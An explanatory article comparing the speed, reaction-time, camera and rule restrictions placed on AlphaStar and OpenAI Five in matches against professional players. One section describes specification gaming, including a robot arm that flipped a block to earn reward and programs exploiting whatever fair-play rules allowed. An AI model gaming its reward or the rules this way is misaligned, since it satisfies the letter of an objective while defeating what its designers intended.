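# Speed limits, camera access and restricted game rules in AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

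## The two games and how the programs were connected to them

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were AI programs that played video games against professional players in 2018 and 2019. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a two-player war game. OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. Both programs beat some of the world's best players under limits that their own developers set. These limits, or fair-play rules, covered how fast the program could act, how soon it could respond, how much of the game it could see at once, and which version of the game the two sides played. They were meant to make matches against humans a fair comparison, but players and researchers soon disagreed about whether they did.

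### StarCraft II and Dota 2

In Blizzard Entertainment's StarCraft II, each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) and starts with a small base and a few workers. The races have different units and buildings, and most professionals specialise in one. Workers gather minerals and gas, which players spend on buildings, research and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Games usually last between a few minutes and an hour.

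Much of the game is hidden from players, for two reasons described in *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), the paper with which DeepMind and Blizzard opened the game to AI researchers. A "fog of war" conceals whatever is out of sight of a player's own units, so players must send scouts to see what the opponent is building. The screen also shows only one part of the map in detail, next to a coarse overview called the minimap, so a player who moves the view to a distant battle loses the close view of their base.

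In Dota 2, made by Valve, each of the ten players controls a single character, called a hero, with its own abilities. The two teams have bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying a structure called the ancient in the enemy base. Weak computer-controlled soldiers, called "creeps", constantly march out of both bases. Heroes collect gold by killing creeps and spend it on items that make the heroes stronger. Dota 2 also has a fog of war, and a game takes about 45 minutes. The teams choose their heroes in a draft before the game begins. The full game had 117 heroes when OpenAI Five played its last matches, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), but the pool in those matches was much smaller.

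Both games give players a matchmaking rating, or MMR, which rises with wins, falls with losses, and is used to pair players of similar skill. Blizzard gave DeepMind the formula behind StarCraft II's ratings. A player rated *r* beats an opponent rated *s* with a probability of about Φ((*r* − *s*)/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a player with a 568-point lead wins roughly 84% of the time. StarCraft II sorts players by rating into seven leagues, from Bronze up to Grandmaster, which is limited to the top 200 players in each region. Dota 2 uses an unrelated scale, on which a rating of 2,500 in 2018 was a little below the middle of the player base and 5,500 was at the 99th percentile.

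### Why speed matters, and how players count it

StarCraft players distinguish macro, the management of the economy, production and the overall plan, from micro, the control of individual units in combat. A player has to do both at once, and good planning doesn't help if the orders come too late. The usual measure of speed is actions per minute (APM). Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues say that most people play at 30 to 300 APM, rising with skill, and that professionals often spike above 500.

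Raw actions per minute (APM) overstate how much humans do, because many of their clicks and key presses have no effect. Korzekwa (2019) tested this on himself in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, playing one game against the computer normally and another with as much pointless clicking and switching between units as he could manage. His average rose from 50 APM to 130, and the two games went about equally well. Effective APM is meant to correct for this by leaving out repeated or pointless commands, but there is no agreed rule for which ones to leave out. For programs, StarCraft II's own counter could also register one agent action, meaning one command as the program issues it, as up to three actions.

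The marine, a cheap Terran soldier with a gun and little health, shows the value of fast control. One of its worst enemies is the baneling, a Zerg creature that runs into a group of soldiers and explodes, hurting everything nearby. Banelings can kill a whole group of marines standing together. If the player gives each marine or small cluster a separate order to run in its own direction just before contact, an explosion catches only one or two of them and the rest keep shooting. Kotaku's *How To Play StarCraft On A Completely Different Level* describes Innovation, whom it calls the world's best player, doing this by hand with thirty marines against 25 banelings, when a few banelings would normally have been enough to kill them all.

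That was an exhibition by an exceptional player with nothing else to attend to, but a program can do the same sort of thing all game. Hobbyists built the bot Automaton 2000 with the game's map editor purely to show off micro. In one demonstration, its marines alternated between retreating and firing. In the forum thread *Automaton 2000 micro bot*, its makers recall being disappointed when they measured its speed at 250, until they noticed that the figure was per second. That is 15,000 APM, about 25 times what the fastest humans reach. In practice, a marine controlled this way is stronger than the price Blizzard set for it reflects.

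Speed limits came up because StarCraft II was designed for human players. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the AlphaStar paper published in *Nature* in October 2019, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues write that Blizzard designed the game around the physical limits of human players and that "removing those constraints changes the nature of the game". Whether a unit's strength justifies its cost depends on how well the player can control it. An army that is poor value for a person may therefore be excellent value for a machine, and a strategy that works between humans may stop working altogether when a machine plays.

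In Dota 2, timing matters more than the number of actions. In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot And I Have Opinions*, Irpan (2017) pointed out that a StarCraft program can spread extra actions over a whole army, whereas a Dota player has one hero, who can usefully do only so much in a second. Many spells take a moment to cast, and a player who stuns the caster in that moment stops the spell. Berner and colleagues accordingly treat reaction time, the delay between an event in the game and the player's first action in response, as the main measure of dexterity in Dota 2, and APM as the measure for games like StarCraft.

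StarCraft bots had played at inhuman speeds for years before AlphaStar, but people kept beating them. The BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game* reported that the South Korean professional Song Byung-gu beat four bots in a total of 27 minutes at a 2017 event in Seoul, including a Norwegian bot that managed 19,000 actions a minute. Song attributed the result to the bots' excessive caution. According to the *Nature* paper, no StarCraft bot before AlphaStar had defeated even high-level casual players, although the most successful ones issued tens of thousands of actions a minute or viewed the entire map at once. Because all these bots had poor judgement, their results did not show how much speed would help a program with fairly good judgement.

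### Data in, commands out

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five each received a structured description of the game and sent back commands in a fixed format, without using a monitor or a mouse.

A program can connect to StarCraft II in three ways through DeepMind and Blizzard's research software, according to the thesis *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents for playing StarCraft II* (2021). The first provides a picture close to what a human sees. The second provides "feature layers", simplified maps that each show one thing, such as unit type or health. Through either of these, a program can give only the commands that a human player could give. The third, the raw interface, provides a list of units and their properties instead of a picture, and it accepts more powerful commands, such as selecting any set of units wherever they are on the map.

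AlphaStar used the raw interface, which gave it a list of units and buildings. In the version that the *Nature* paper describes, the list could hold up to 512 of them, with details such as type, position and health. The program responded with an action, the units to carry it out, a target, and the time to wait before looking again. The fog of war still applied, so the list left out units that a human opponent had hidden. But it included some things that a person has to remember or work out, such as how long until a visible unit can fire again. Korzekwa notes that AlphaStar could not hit the wrong key or miss with the mouse, because it specified targets by coordinates and unit identifiers. In its first matches, it had no screen to move. DeepMind later added a camera interface, which gives full information for one screen-sized area and requires the program to use actions to move that area.

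OpenAI Five connected through Valve's Bot API, an interface for computer-controlled players. OpenAI (2018) described the input as about 20,000 numbers covering everything a human is allowed to know, such as positions, health and items. The output was eight values that specified what the hero should do, to whom or where, and after what delay. Five copies of the network played at once, one for each hero, and could not send each other messages. Hand-written scripts, rather than the network, decided which items to buy and controlled the courier, the creature that carries purchases to the heroes.

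### How the programs learned

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate people. It used 971,000 replays (recorded games) by players in roughly the top fifth of the ranking, and the network learned to predict the human player's next action. Imitation alone produced a program that ranked above 84% of human players. DeepMind then improved it with reinforcement learning, in which a program plays, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to it. AlphaStar's main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Its opponents came from a "league" of current and past versions, including some trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. DeepMind also penalised the program for drifting too far from the human play it had started with. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement of the first matches, attributes the program's modest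 average APM partly to the human replays, since a program that imitates people also picks up their pace.

OpenAI Five learned without any human games. It began with random settings and played against itself, facing its current version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. At first the heroes wandered about the map, but within several days they were following basic human strategies. Winning alone gives little feedback in such a long game, so OpenAI also rewarded things that Dota players track, such as kills and wealth, and subtracted the rewards the other team earned. OpenAI calculated that by the spring of 2019 the program had played about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months.

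Neither reward distinguished good judgement from speed. If the interface allowed it, winning a battle with a burst of orders that no human could give was rewarded as much as winning it with a clever ambush. AlphaStar's tie to human play discouraged such habits but did not prevent them. The fair-play rules had to do that, and training for the equivalent of centuries left plenty of time for a program to develop tactics that exploited whatever the rules allowed.

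*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Its opening example is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm according to the height of the red block's bottom face, and it turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. *Specification gaming* counts the training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward. On that reading, a cap on clicks or a restricted camera is also part of the specification, and designers can get it wrong in the same way.

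### The matches

- **August 2017:** OpenAI's one-against-one Dota 2 bot, the forerunner of OpenAI Five, beats top professionals at The International, the game's annual world championship.
- **June 2018:** OpenAI announces that OpenAI Five has beaten several amateur teams and taken two of its first three games against a semi-professional one.
- **5 August 2018:** OpenAI Five wins a public best-of-three, two games to one, against a team of former professionals and commentators.
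- **August 2018:** OpenAI Five loses to professionals at The International.
- **12 December 2018:** AlphaStar beats Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 in private. TLO, a Zerg specialist, plays as Protoss.
- **19 December 2018:** AlphaStar beats Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a Protoss specialist, 5–0, again in private.
- **24 January 2019:** DeepMind makes both results public. MaNa beats a new version of AlphaStar, with a camera, in a live exhibition game.
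- **13 April 2019:** OpenAI Five beats OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0.
- **18–21 April 2019:** OpenAI Five plays all comers online and wins 99.4% of 7,257 games.
- **July 2019:** Blizzard and DeepMind announce that AlphaStar will play anonymously on Battle.net, StarCraft II's online service, against European players who opt in.
- **30 October 2019:** DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* announcement (2019) reports the outcome of the online games: Grandmaster level with all three races, above 99.8% of active players.

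## OpenAI Five's reaction time and access to game data

OpenAI set no separate limit on clicks for OpenAI Five. The program's speed depended on how often it received data from the game and how long its orders took to arrive. Dota 2 updates 30 times a second. On every fourth update, or frame, OpenAI Five received a new description of the game and chose one action for each hero. Each hero could therefore act at most 7.5 times a second, or 450 times a minute. In June 2018 OpenAI put the average at 150 to 170 actions per minute. Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five skipped frames so that the game would run faster in training and the program's reactions would be closer to human ones.

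### From four frames to 217 milliseconds

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, explained the program's reaction time in June 2018 in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*. He compared the four-frame cycle to playing with closed eyes and opening them every fourth frame. Something that happens in the game may fall on any frame of the cycle, so the program receives news of it 0, 1, 2 or 3 frames later. It can respond on the next frame. At about 33 milliseconds (ms) a frame, the average is:

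(0 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 4 + 1 = 2.5 frames, and 2.5 × 33 ms = 82.5 ms

OpenAI published this reaction time as 80 ms and acknowledged that it was faster than a human's. Individual reactions could take from one to four frames, or roughly 33 to 133 ms. The 80 ms figure excludes the time the network needed to compute its answer. The 2017 one-against-one bot was even faster, reacting in two frames, or 67 ms. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) described that bot as acting "at a frequency comparable to humans", which may be true of its number of actions but does not account for its reaction time.

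In July 2018, before the public match on 5 August, OpenAI raised OpenAI Five's reaction time to 200 ms. The Register (2018) still listed the change for The International later in August and described it as giving the human players a chance.

The figure for the final program is slightly higher. Berner and colleagues explain that the game no longer waited for the network. It ran on for four more frames while the network processed an observation, and only then did the resulting action take effect. The earliest possible response therefore came five frames after an event instead of one, and the latest came after eight (167 to 267 ms). The average was 6.5 frames, or 217 ms, which is Brockman's 2.5 frames plus one extra cycle of four. OpenAI's July announcement gives no calculation for its 200 ms figure, which is only half a frame lower and may describe the same arrangement in round numbers.

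The longer delay also let OpenAI use its computers more efficiently, because the game and the network could run at the same time without either waiting for the other. Berner and colleagues present the slower reactions as a tradeoff for this efficiency, but the delay also made the match fairer.

OpenAI Five timed its actions less precisely than OpenAI's first description suggested. Each action came with a setting that could delay it by up to three frames, so the program could in principle act on any frame. In June 2018 OpenAI called such frame-perfect timing trivial for OpenAI Five. But Berner and colleagues report that the network never learned to use the setting, and that acting at the start of each cycle worked better.

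"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" compares OpenAI Five with a typical human reaction time of 250 ms, taken from a study of first-year medical students. OpenAI found little reliable data on Dota professionals and suspected that 250 ms is too low for someone in the middle of a game. That seems right, because a person in a laboratory test typically waits for a known signal and gives a prepared response. A Dota player has to recognise which spell an enemy is casting, decide on an answer and move the mouse to the target. OpenAI Five's 217 ms covered all of this, so its real advantage was probably larger than the 33 ms between the two averages.

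The developers of a program for the fighting game Blade & Soul used a better benchmark for reaction time. According to *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), they gave it an average delay of 230 ms to match the average reaction time of professionals in the same game. With that delay, its results against professionals still depended heavily on its fighting style. An aggressive version won 92% of its games, a defensive one 50% and a balanced one 42%.

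### What a delay leaves unequal

A delay sets a minimum time between a surprising event and the response to it. Humans and programs differ in several other ways that affect how quickly they seem to act.

OpenAI Five's reaction time did not depend on what was happening in the game. It varied by 100 ms, but only because events fell on different frames of the cycle. People slow down when they are tired, startled or looking at something else. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a paper on whether contests between humans and programs can be fair, counts reaction speed under "output fairness", along with the actions each side can take. Whether fear, fatigue and other states affect both sides' play falls under "psychological fairness". Smerity, in *What to pay attention to in the OpenAI Five Benchmark*, notes that Dota players lose control out of anger and hit the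 wrong key. A delay of 217 ms has no effect on either. Developers could make a program less regular by adding randomness to its actions, a method that Canaan and colleagues note from research on Atari games, but OpenAI chose a steady delay.

A delay also matters much less when an event is predictable. A good player who expects a spell can begin to dodge before the enemy casts it, and a program that trains with a delay can learn to start early too. OpenAI Five's input included the estimated time until a projectile would hit the hero. Because it had this estimate well in advance, the program could time its response to the impact despite a delay of a fifth of a second.

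Coordination is harder to equalise. Five human players see different parts of the map, react at different speeds and have to tell each other what they intend. The five copies of OpenAI Five's network received almost identical data on the same frames. Irpan (2018) pointed out that this made messages between them largely unnecessary. Each copy could work out what the other four had done from changes in the data. For example, if a teammate's mana (the energy that spells use up) had dropped and one of its spells had begun to recharge, it had just cast that spell. Slowing all five copies by the same amount didn't change this shared view, so they could still respond to the same event together.

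Berner and colleagues describe a step in the final network that combined a quarter of each copy's processed input with that of the other four before the copies chose their actions. This gave the copies a direct link that human teammates do not have, but it may have added little because their inputs were already nearly the same. OpenAI did not test the step's effect.

### Data that humans have to look for

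OpenAI Five's second advantage was not having to look for information. In the final version, each hero's network received about 16,000 values through Valve's bot interface every 133 ms. These values covered up to 189 units, including heroes, creeps and buildings. They included each unit's exact position, facing direction, speed, attack damage and about two seconds of health history. For heroes, they also included details such as mana and items carried. A human can find most of this on the screen or in menus, but Canaan and colleagues note that a player would have to click on each unit in turn to read values that OpenAI Five received for all of them at once.

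OpenAI's scripts used visible information to estimate a few values that the game does not show directly, such as the time since a unit's last attack. Other scripts removed actions that could not succeed at that moment, for instance because a spell was still recharging or had no target nearby. As a result, OpenAI Five could rarely try to cast a spell that was not ready, as a human player can. In the two games against OG, it had an average of about eight kinds of action to choose from after this filtering.

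For a time, the input data also left out shrapnel zones, where projectiles rain down on enemies, even though humans can see these zones on the screen. The program learned to walk out of them because its health was falling, but it did not learn to avoid entering them.

OpenAI generally maintained that the program had only information that a human could also obtain, and the fog of war did apply to it. But Berner and colleagues' list of changes made during training shows that on 18 August 2018 they removed what they call "cheating" observations (their quotation marks), which they do not explain. Training had begun on 30 June, so the version that played on 5 August presumably still had these observations, while the one that played at The International on 22 and 23 August did not. Without knowing what the observations contained, it is impossible to tell whether they made any difference on 5 August.

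#### OpenAI's reasons and the objections

OpenAI gave two reasons for using game data instead of screen images. Drawing every frame of every training game would have taken thousands more graphics processors, and the project was meant to study planning and decisions rather than image recognition. Berner and colleagues concede that the program received all its information at once, while a human has to click around for it, but they do not believe this introduced "significant bias" into the comparison with humans.

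In June 2018 OpenAI also argued that the playing field was "relatively equitable" because people had learned from the bot and adapted to it. Dozens of professionals had practised against the one-against-one version, and the commentator and former professional William "Blitz" Lee said that it had changed how people thought about one-against-one play. This is good evidence that the bot's play contained ideas worth copying, but much weaker evidence that the two sides could see and react equally well, since people can learn from an opponent that has large advantages over them.

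Matthew Gault's article for the technology site Motherboard, excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Beating Humans At 'Dota 2' Because It's Basically Cheating*, attributed OpenAI Five's August 2018 wins partly to "an inhuman advantage". As Canaan and colleagues summarise the article, tournament organisers had disqualified humans for using mice programmed to carry out several commands at once, and OpenAI Five played like a whole team with such mice "and telepathy". Gault wanted the program to learn from the picture on the screen.

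Irpan, by contrast, did not object to the program's ability to observe the game, though he thought it was "well beyond any human capability". Canaan and colleagues also oppose requiring programs to play from the picture, because research on games would then have to wait for progress in computer vision. They add that a program that did so would still judge distances better than a person, for example when deciding whether an enemy is within range of a spell.

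The Register objected that the bots saw the whole map at once. Brockman replied that map awareness is a basic skill for humans, who can scroll around, glance at the minimap and jump between units with keys. That is true, but it doesn't address how long players take to find the information, which was the objection. Smerity describes a situation in which this time matters. A teammate on the far side of the map comes under attack, and the player can teleport there to help. The player should first check whether the teammate can still be saved, but usually there is no time, and loyalty makes the player want to go. OpenAI Five had the health and position of every visible hero near the fight before it needed to decide.

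A developer can restrict a program's view without rendering images, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar's camera interface, so the work of rendering them does not fully explain OpenAI's choice either. OpenAI never imposed such a limit. The Register (2019) reported that OpenAI Five still saw the whole map when it played OG in April 2019, and that OpenAI's Filip Wolski described the settings as nearly identical to those at The International.

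### What observers noticed

OpenAI Five's fast reactions did not make it especially good at last-hitting, a task that depends on timing the final blow on a creep to collect its gold. In June 2018, when the program's reaction time was still 80 ms, Blitz judged its last-hitting to be about average for Dota players, though its teamwork overwhelmed him. The 2017 bot reacted only 13 ms faster but was excellent at last-hitting. OpenAI estimated that it could get 97 of a possible 101 last hits in the first ten minutes with no opponent in the way. The difference in skill must come mostly from what the two programs had learned.

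Complaints about inhuman reactions continued after OpenAI lengthened the delay. Canaan and colleagues describe an August 2018 blog post by the AI researcher Mike Cook, who viewed the project favourably overall. But he pointed to moments when the bots interrupted a spell or combined powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for humans, even at 200 ms. Even with this delay, if a spell takes longer to cast than the program's slowest reaction, and a hero with a suitable counter is in range, the program has time to stop it every time. A human might sometimes manage this, but in a crowded fight would often notice the spell too late.

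In PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, players from the 5 August match gave other examples. David "MoonMeander" Tan had been about to kill an enemy hero when the courier arrived with a healing salve, which the hero used at once. "No way a human could have done that," he said. The salve is weaker evidence of fast reflexes than it sounds. A hand-written script, not the neural network, controlled the courier. The network's input included the position of its team's courier, so it could have been ready to use the salve as soon as it arrived.

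Ioannis "Fogged" Loucas said that human teams stop to wonder whether they are stronger than their opponents, whereas the program would recognize its advantage and attack instantly. This speed probably came more from its access to game data than from its reaction time. To judge a fight, a human team has to gather facts about up to ten heroes and agree on what they mean. OpenAI Five received these facts as input and had played an enormous number of similar fights. A longer reaction time would have delayed each attack by a fraction of a second, but the program still wouldn't have hesitated as human teams do.

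OpenAI researcher David Farhi had a similar impression. He said after the August match that the bots still seemed to have "a much faster reaction when something shocking happens" (Ellis, *AI hangs some of the world's top Dota 2 players*). This fits the point about variation, because a shock slows people down but didn't change OpenAI Five's delay. The gap would therefore be widest in the moments that spectators remember.

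Irpan found the program's reactions more believable by April 2019. After the games against OG, he wrote that the bots resembled a player with "really good mechanics, rather than superhuman mechanics", and that their most impressive plays looked very difficult but not impossible for a human. He did not know whether OpenAI had added a delay, but he guessed that the program still took in data at the same rate and waited a fixed time between choosing an action and carrying it out. Berner and colleagues later described a similar process.

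The reaction time was already 200 ms in August 2018, when Cook and the players found some of the bots' actions inhuman, and it was 217 ms in April 2019. The extra 17 ms can hardly explain the change in impression. By then, eight more months of training had changed how the program played, and different people were judging different games.

#### The missing experiment

OpenAI published no experiment that measured how much the delay affected the program's win rate. Berner and colleagues ran ablations, changing one part of the system at a time, such as the amount of data per training step, the reward or the number of heroes, but they never varied the delay or the four-frame cycle. When OpenAI announced the 200 ms figure, it said, without giving numbers, that it had seen no evidence of changes in gameplay and that the program's strength came more from teamwork and coordination than from reflexes.

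OpenAI could have run this test at a small scale. It already rated new versions by playing them against a pool of 83 older ones, so it could have trained otherwise identical versions with delays of, say, 80, 217 and 400 ms and compared their ratings. Each version would have needed separate training, because a network trained with one delay will mistime its actions with another. The ratings would have been only a rough guide to play against people, who make different mistakes than the older versions do.

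The only available evidence is indirect, and it suggests that OpenAI Five's success depended on much more than fast reactions. At nearly the same reaction time, OpenAI Five lost to professionals in August 2018 and beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019. A second program that OpenAI trained from scratch in 2019, with the same four-frame cycle, won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. Differences in learned skill were therefore large enough to decide matches when speed was about equal. But all of these programs reacted about as fast as a human in a laboratory, or faster, and had the same instant access to data, so the comparisons don't show how OpenAI Five would have done against OG without those advantages.

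## The heroes, items and rules removed from OpenAI Five's matches

OpenAI Five never played the full game of Dota 2. For its first matches, OpenAI reduced the hero pool to five and removed several central features for both teams. It restored most of the features over the next ten months, but more than eighty per cent of the heroes remained excluded. The table below shows the rules at four stages, based on the list OpenAI published in July 2018, accounts of The International, and the final paper by Berner and colleagues.

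| | June 2018 | 5 August 2018 | The International, August 2018 | OG match, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroes | Five | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| Line-ups | Same five for both teams | Draft; audience picked for the program in game three | Set in advance | Draft |
| Wards, Roshan, invisibility items | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Summons and illusions | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
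| Other banned items | Divine Rapier, Bottle, Quelling Blade, Boots of Travel, Tome of Knowledge, Infused Raindrop | Divine Rapier, Bottle | Divine Rapier; accounts differ on Bottle | None |
| Scan (a check for enemies in a chosen area) | Banned | Banned | Not stated | Not among the listed limits |
| Couriers | Five per team, invulnerable | Five per team, invulnerable | One per team, can be killed | One per team, can be killed |

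### What each missing feature does

A ward is an item that a player places on the map to see the area around it for a few minutes. Good teams use wards to spot an attack forming or an enemy collecting gold alone, and they hunt for the other side's wards. Without wards, each team could see only the areas around its heroes, creeps and buildings.

Roshan is a monster that usually takes several heroes to kill. The team that kills it gets an item that brings its carrier back to life, and Canaan and colleagues note that fights over Roshan often decide games. Trying to kill it is also risky, because heroes who are fighting it can't defend their towers. Paez, in *Elon Musk's OpenAI Dota Dreamteam Sounds Pretty Weak, Actually*, compared Dota without wards and Roshan to tee-ball, the children's version of baseball.

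The June rules also made both teams play the same five heroes, Necrophos, Sniper, Viper, Crystal Maiden and Lich, which players call a mirror match. Neither team could pick heroes that work well together or spoil the enemy's plan, as teams normally do. The ban on invisibility items removed a common way to set up an ambush or escape one.

Summons are extra fighters that a player calls up, and illusions are copies of a hero. A player can send them to attack a tower on one side of the map while the hero is on the other. This helps with split-pushing, a strategy in which a team that expects to lose a direct fight avoids the enemy and damages buildings where the enemy isn't.

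The courier rule changed the game a great deal. In ordinary Dota at the time, five players shared one courier, and the enemy could kill it. OpenAI gave every hero its own invulnerable courier, and acknowledged in *The International 2018* (2018) that this had produced the program's "signature high-pressure playstyle". The couriers kept bringing healing items, so wounded heroes could go on attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. The salve that kept MoonMeander from getting a kill on 5 August was one of these deliveries. Human players could not wait for the attackers to run low on health or cut off the supply.

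### Unfinished features and fairness rules

OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that most of these restrictions existed because it had not yet integrated parts of the game, and in July it gave the same reason for those that remained. Most of them therefore had nothing to do with fairness. Canaan and colleagues say complaints on game forums pushed OpenAI to drop most of the restrictions.

The Game Haus (2019) reported that summons and illusions were banned to stop the program from having an unfair advantage, not because illusions were too complicated for it. Berner and colleagues, however, say they wanted to avoid the technical complexity of controlling several units at once. The developers are the better source on their own motives, but the ban may also have protected the human players. A program that had learned to control a hero and several copies separately, with a new order every 133 milliseconds,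 would have raised the same problem of superhuman unit control in Dota as in StarCraft.

OpenAI made the couriers invulnerable. The Game Haus explained this as protection for the program, since humans could otherwise have attacked something that the neural network did not control. But invulnerable couriers could also scout the enemy and absorb attacks without dying, so OpenAI had to add a second rule, for fairness, that forbade both sides from using them in these ways.

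The longer reaction time of 200 milliseconds was a fairness rule, and the fixed line-ups at The International were partly one too. According to The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros*, OpenAI's engineers and the human team agreed on the line-ups to balance the sides, but the article also says they were chosen in advance to save time. OpenAI, however, says that a third party provided the line-ups.

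A slower reaction time makes the program's task harder, so a win counts for more. A win counts for less when OpenAI leaves out a feature because the program cannot use it, since the program might have lost with that feature included. One such feature is Divine Rapier, a very powerful weapon that falls to the ground when its owner dies and that anyone can then pick up. OpenAI Five got access to it in November 2018 without trouble. But when OpenAI trained the second program from scratch in 2019, the program began using the weapon and its overall play got worse. When OpenAI repeated the run with the weapon banned, the program's rating kept improving.

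### Decisions made by scripts

In the final version, hand-written scripts still bought items, flew the courier, and chose which of a hero's abilities to improve and which items to keep ready for use. The scripts followed a fixed list for each hero when buying lasting equipment. They replaced consumable items, such as healing supplies, whenever one ran out, but stopped after a certain point in the game. Berner and colleagues shuffled the equipment lists during training so that the network would meet opponents with different equipment. The shuffling drew on what people usually buy for each hero, and this was the only place where the system relied on data from human games.

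In an April 2019 Reddit question session opened by a team member posting as nadipity, OpenAI's developers said they had trained the network to choose which items to keep ready. It learned to do this about as well as the script but no better, and when training became unstable in the weeks before the OG match, they went back to the script. OpenAI had at first left out the tango, a cheap healing item that heroes use by eating a tree, because the program received no data about trees. It later trained the network with tangos for about a month but withdrew them roughly a week before the match.

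In December 2018, OpenAI permanently moved control of buyback, the option to pay gold to revive a dead hero at once, from a script to the network. At first the network used buyback worse than the script had, and the rest of its strategy began to adapt to games with many bad buybacks. OpenAI therefore introduced the change in a small share of training games and gradually increased that share.

The scripts also affected what the network learned. Viewers noticed that OpenAI Five sometimes planted four wards on the same spot. One developer's theory was that it did this to free space for more valuable items. The network could not refuse the wards that the script bought or put them away, but it could use them up by placing them.

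The scripts both helped and limited the program. nadipity described testing different scripted purchases and keeping those with the better win rates, so OpenAI Five started each game with a good list of items to buy and didn't have to learn one. But it couldn't change the list to suit its opponents, as good players do. Berner and colleagues thought the network would eventually have done better without the scripts. ONE Esports reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman called them "a clear weakness that won't change with training".

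### The August benchmark and the audience's draft

On 5 August 2018, OpenAI Five played a best-of-three match against Blitz, Capitalist, Fogged, Merlini and MoonMeander, a team ranked above 99.95% of players. Four of the five had played professionally. Audience volunteers had already lost a warm-up game to it within 14 minutes.

The match was the first in which OpenAI Five drafted its own heroes, though the network had not learned how to draft. It already estimated its chance of winning throughout each game. The developers made up an opening frame for each of the 11 million possible match-ups between two teams from the 18-hero pool and recorded the network's estimate for each (OpenAI, 2018). At each turn, a search program then picked the hero that gave OpenAI Five the best estimated chance of winning, assuming the opponent made the best possible picks in reply.

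After the first draft, OpenAI Five's estimate of its chance of winning was 95%, although human observers thought the line-ups were about even. The program won in under 22 minutes. After the second draft the estimate was 76.2%, and OpenAI Five won in under 25 minutes. For the third game, the audience deliberately chose a bad combination of heroes for the program. The estimate was 2.9% before the start and rose to 17% at one point, but the humans won after almost 36 minutes.

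The network, the human players and the rules on items and couriers were the same in all three games. The estimates came from games that OpenAI Five played against itself, so 2.9% is roughly its expected chance of beating an equally good copy of itself from that position. By these estimates, which ranged from 2.9% to 95%, the draft alone could turn a near-certain win into a near-certain loss. OpenAI Five lost the game it was given a 2.9% chance of winning, which fits the estimate, but one game can't confirm a figure that exact.

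This makes the first two wins harder to interpret. OpenAI Five had played huge numbers of games with random teams from these 18 heroes. Its opponents knew the heroes well, but were used to a game with more than a hundred. Some of the program's advantage on 5 August therefore existed before play began and came from its greater experience with the small pool.

### From Team Secret to OG

OpenAI Five's later matches help to separate the draft from the play that followed it. Berner and colleagues list every match against a strong team, together with its conditions:

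| Date | Opponent | Line-ups | Result for OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Former professionals and commentators | Two drafted, one chosen by the audience | Won 2, lost 1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | Drafted | Won 1, lost 2 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | Set in advance | Lost |
| 23 August 2018 | Team of Chinese stars | Set in advance | Lost |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | Two set in advance, one drafted | Won 3 |
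| 16 January 2019 | SG e-sports | One set in advance, one drafted, two mirror matches | Won 4 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | Two drafted, one "reverse drafted" | Won 3 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | Drafted | Won 2 |

Three conditions changed between the benchmark and The International: the opponents were much stronger, OpenAI Five no longer drafted, and each team had a single courier that could die. OpenAI said it did not believe the courier change was responsible for the two losses, although the program had trained with the new rule for less than a week.

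The private match against Team Secret supports OpenAI on this point. On 9 August, Secret, then ranked fourth in the professional circuit, beat OpenAI Five two games to one with drafting and multiple couriers still in place. The program won the first game in 17 minutes while, according to Brockman, Secret was adjusting to its style. It lost the next two in 49 and 39 minutes. So top professionals could already beat this version under the rules that suited it best, once they had seen how it played.

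At The International, OpenAI Five kept pace with its opponents for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game, then lost to their better long-term planning. The Register's reporter saw its heroes hesitate outside Roshan's lair and cast powerful spells with few or no enemies nearby. Roshan had been part of OpenAI Five's version of the game for at most a couple of months.

The twelve wins that followed clearly show that OpenAI Five could beat professional teams without winning the draft first, because in five of them it had no chance to draft an advantage. Three used line-ups set for The International, and in the two mirror matches against SG e-sports both teams had the same heroes. Another win was "reverse drafted". Berner and colleagues do not explain the term, but presumably each side played the heroes that the other had picked, which would make this a sixth.

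#### The match against OG

OG was the reigning world champion, though Irpan pointed out that one ranking had the team only eleventh in the world by April. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG chose an unorthodox line-up for the first game because it thought the program was weak in early ambushes and unpredictable situations.

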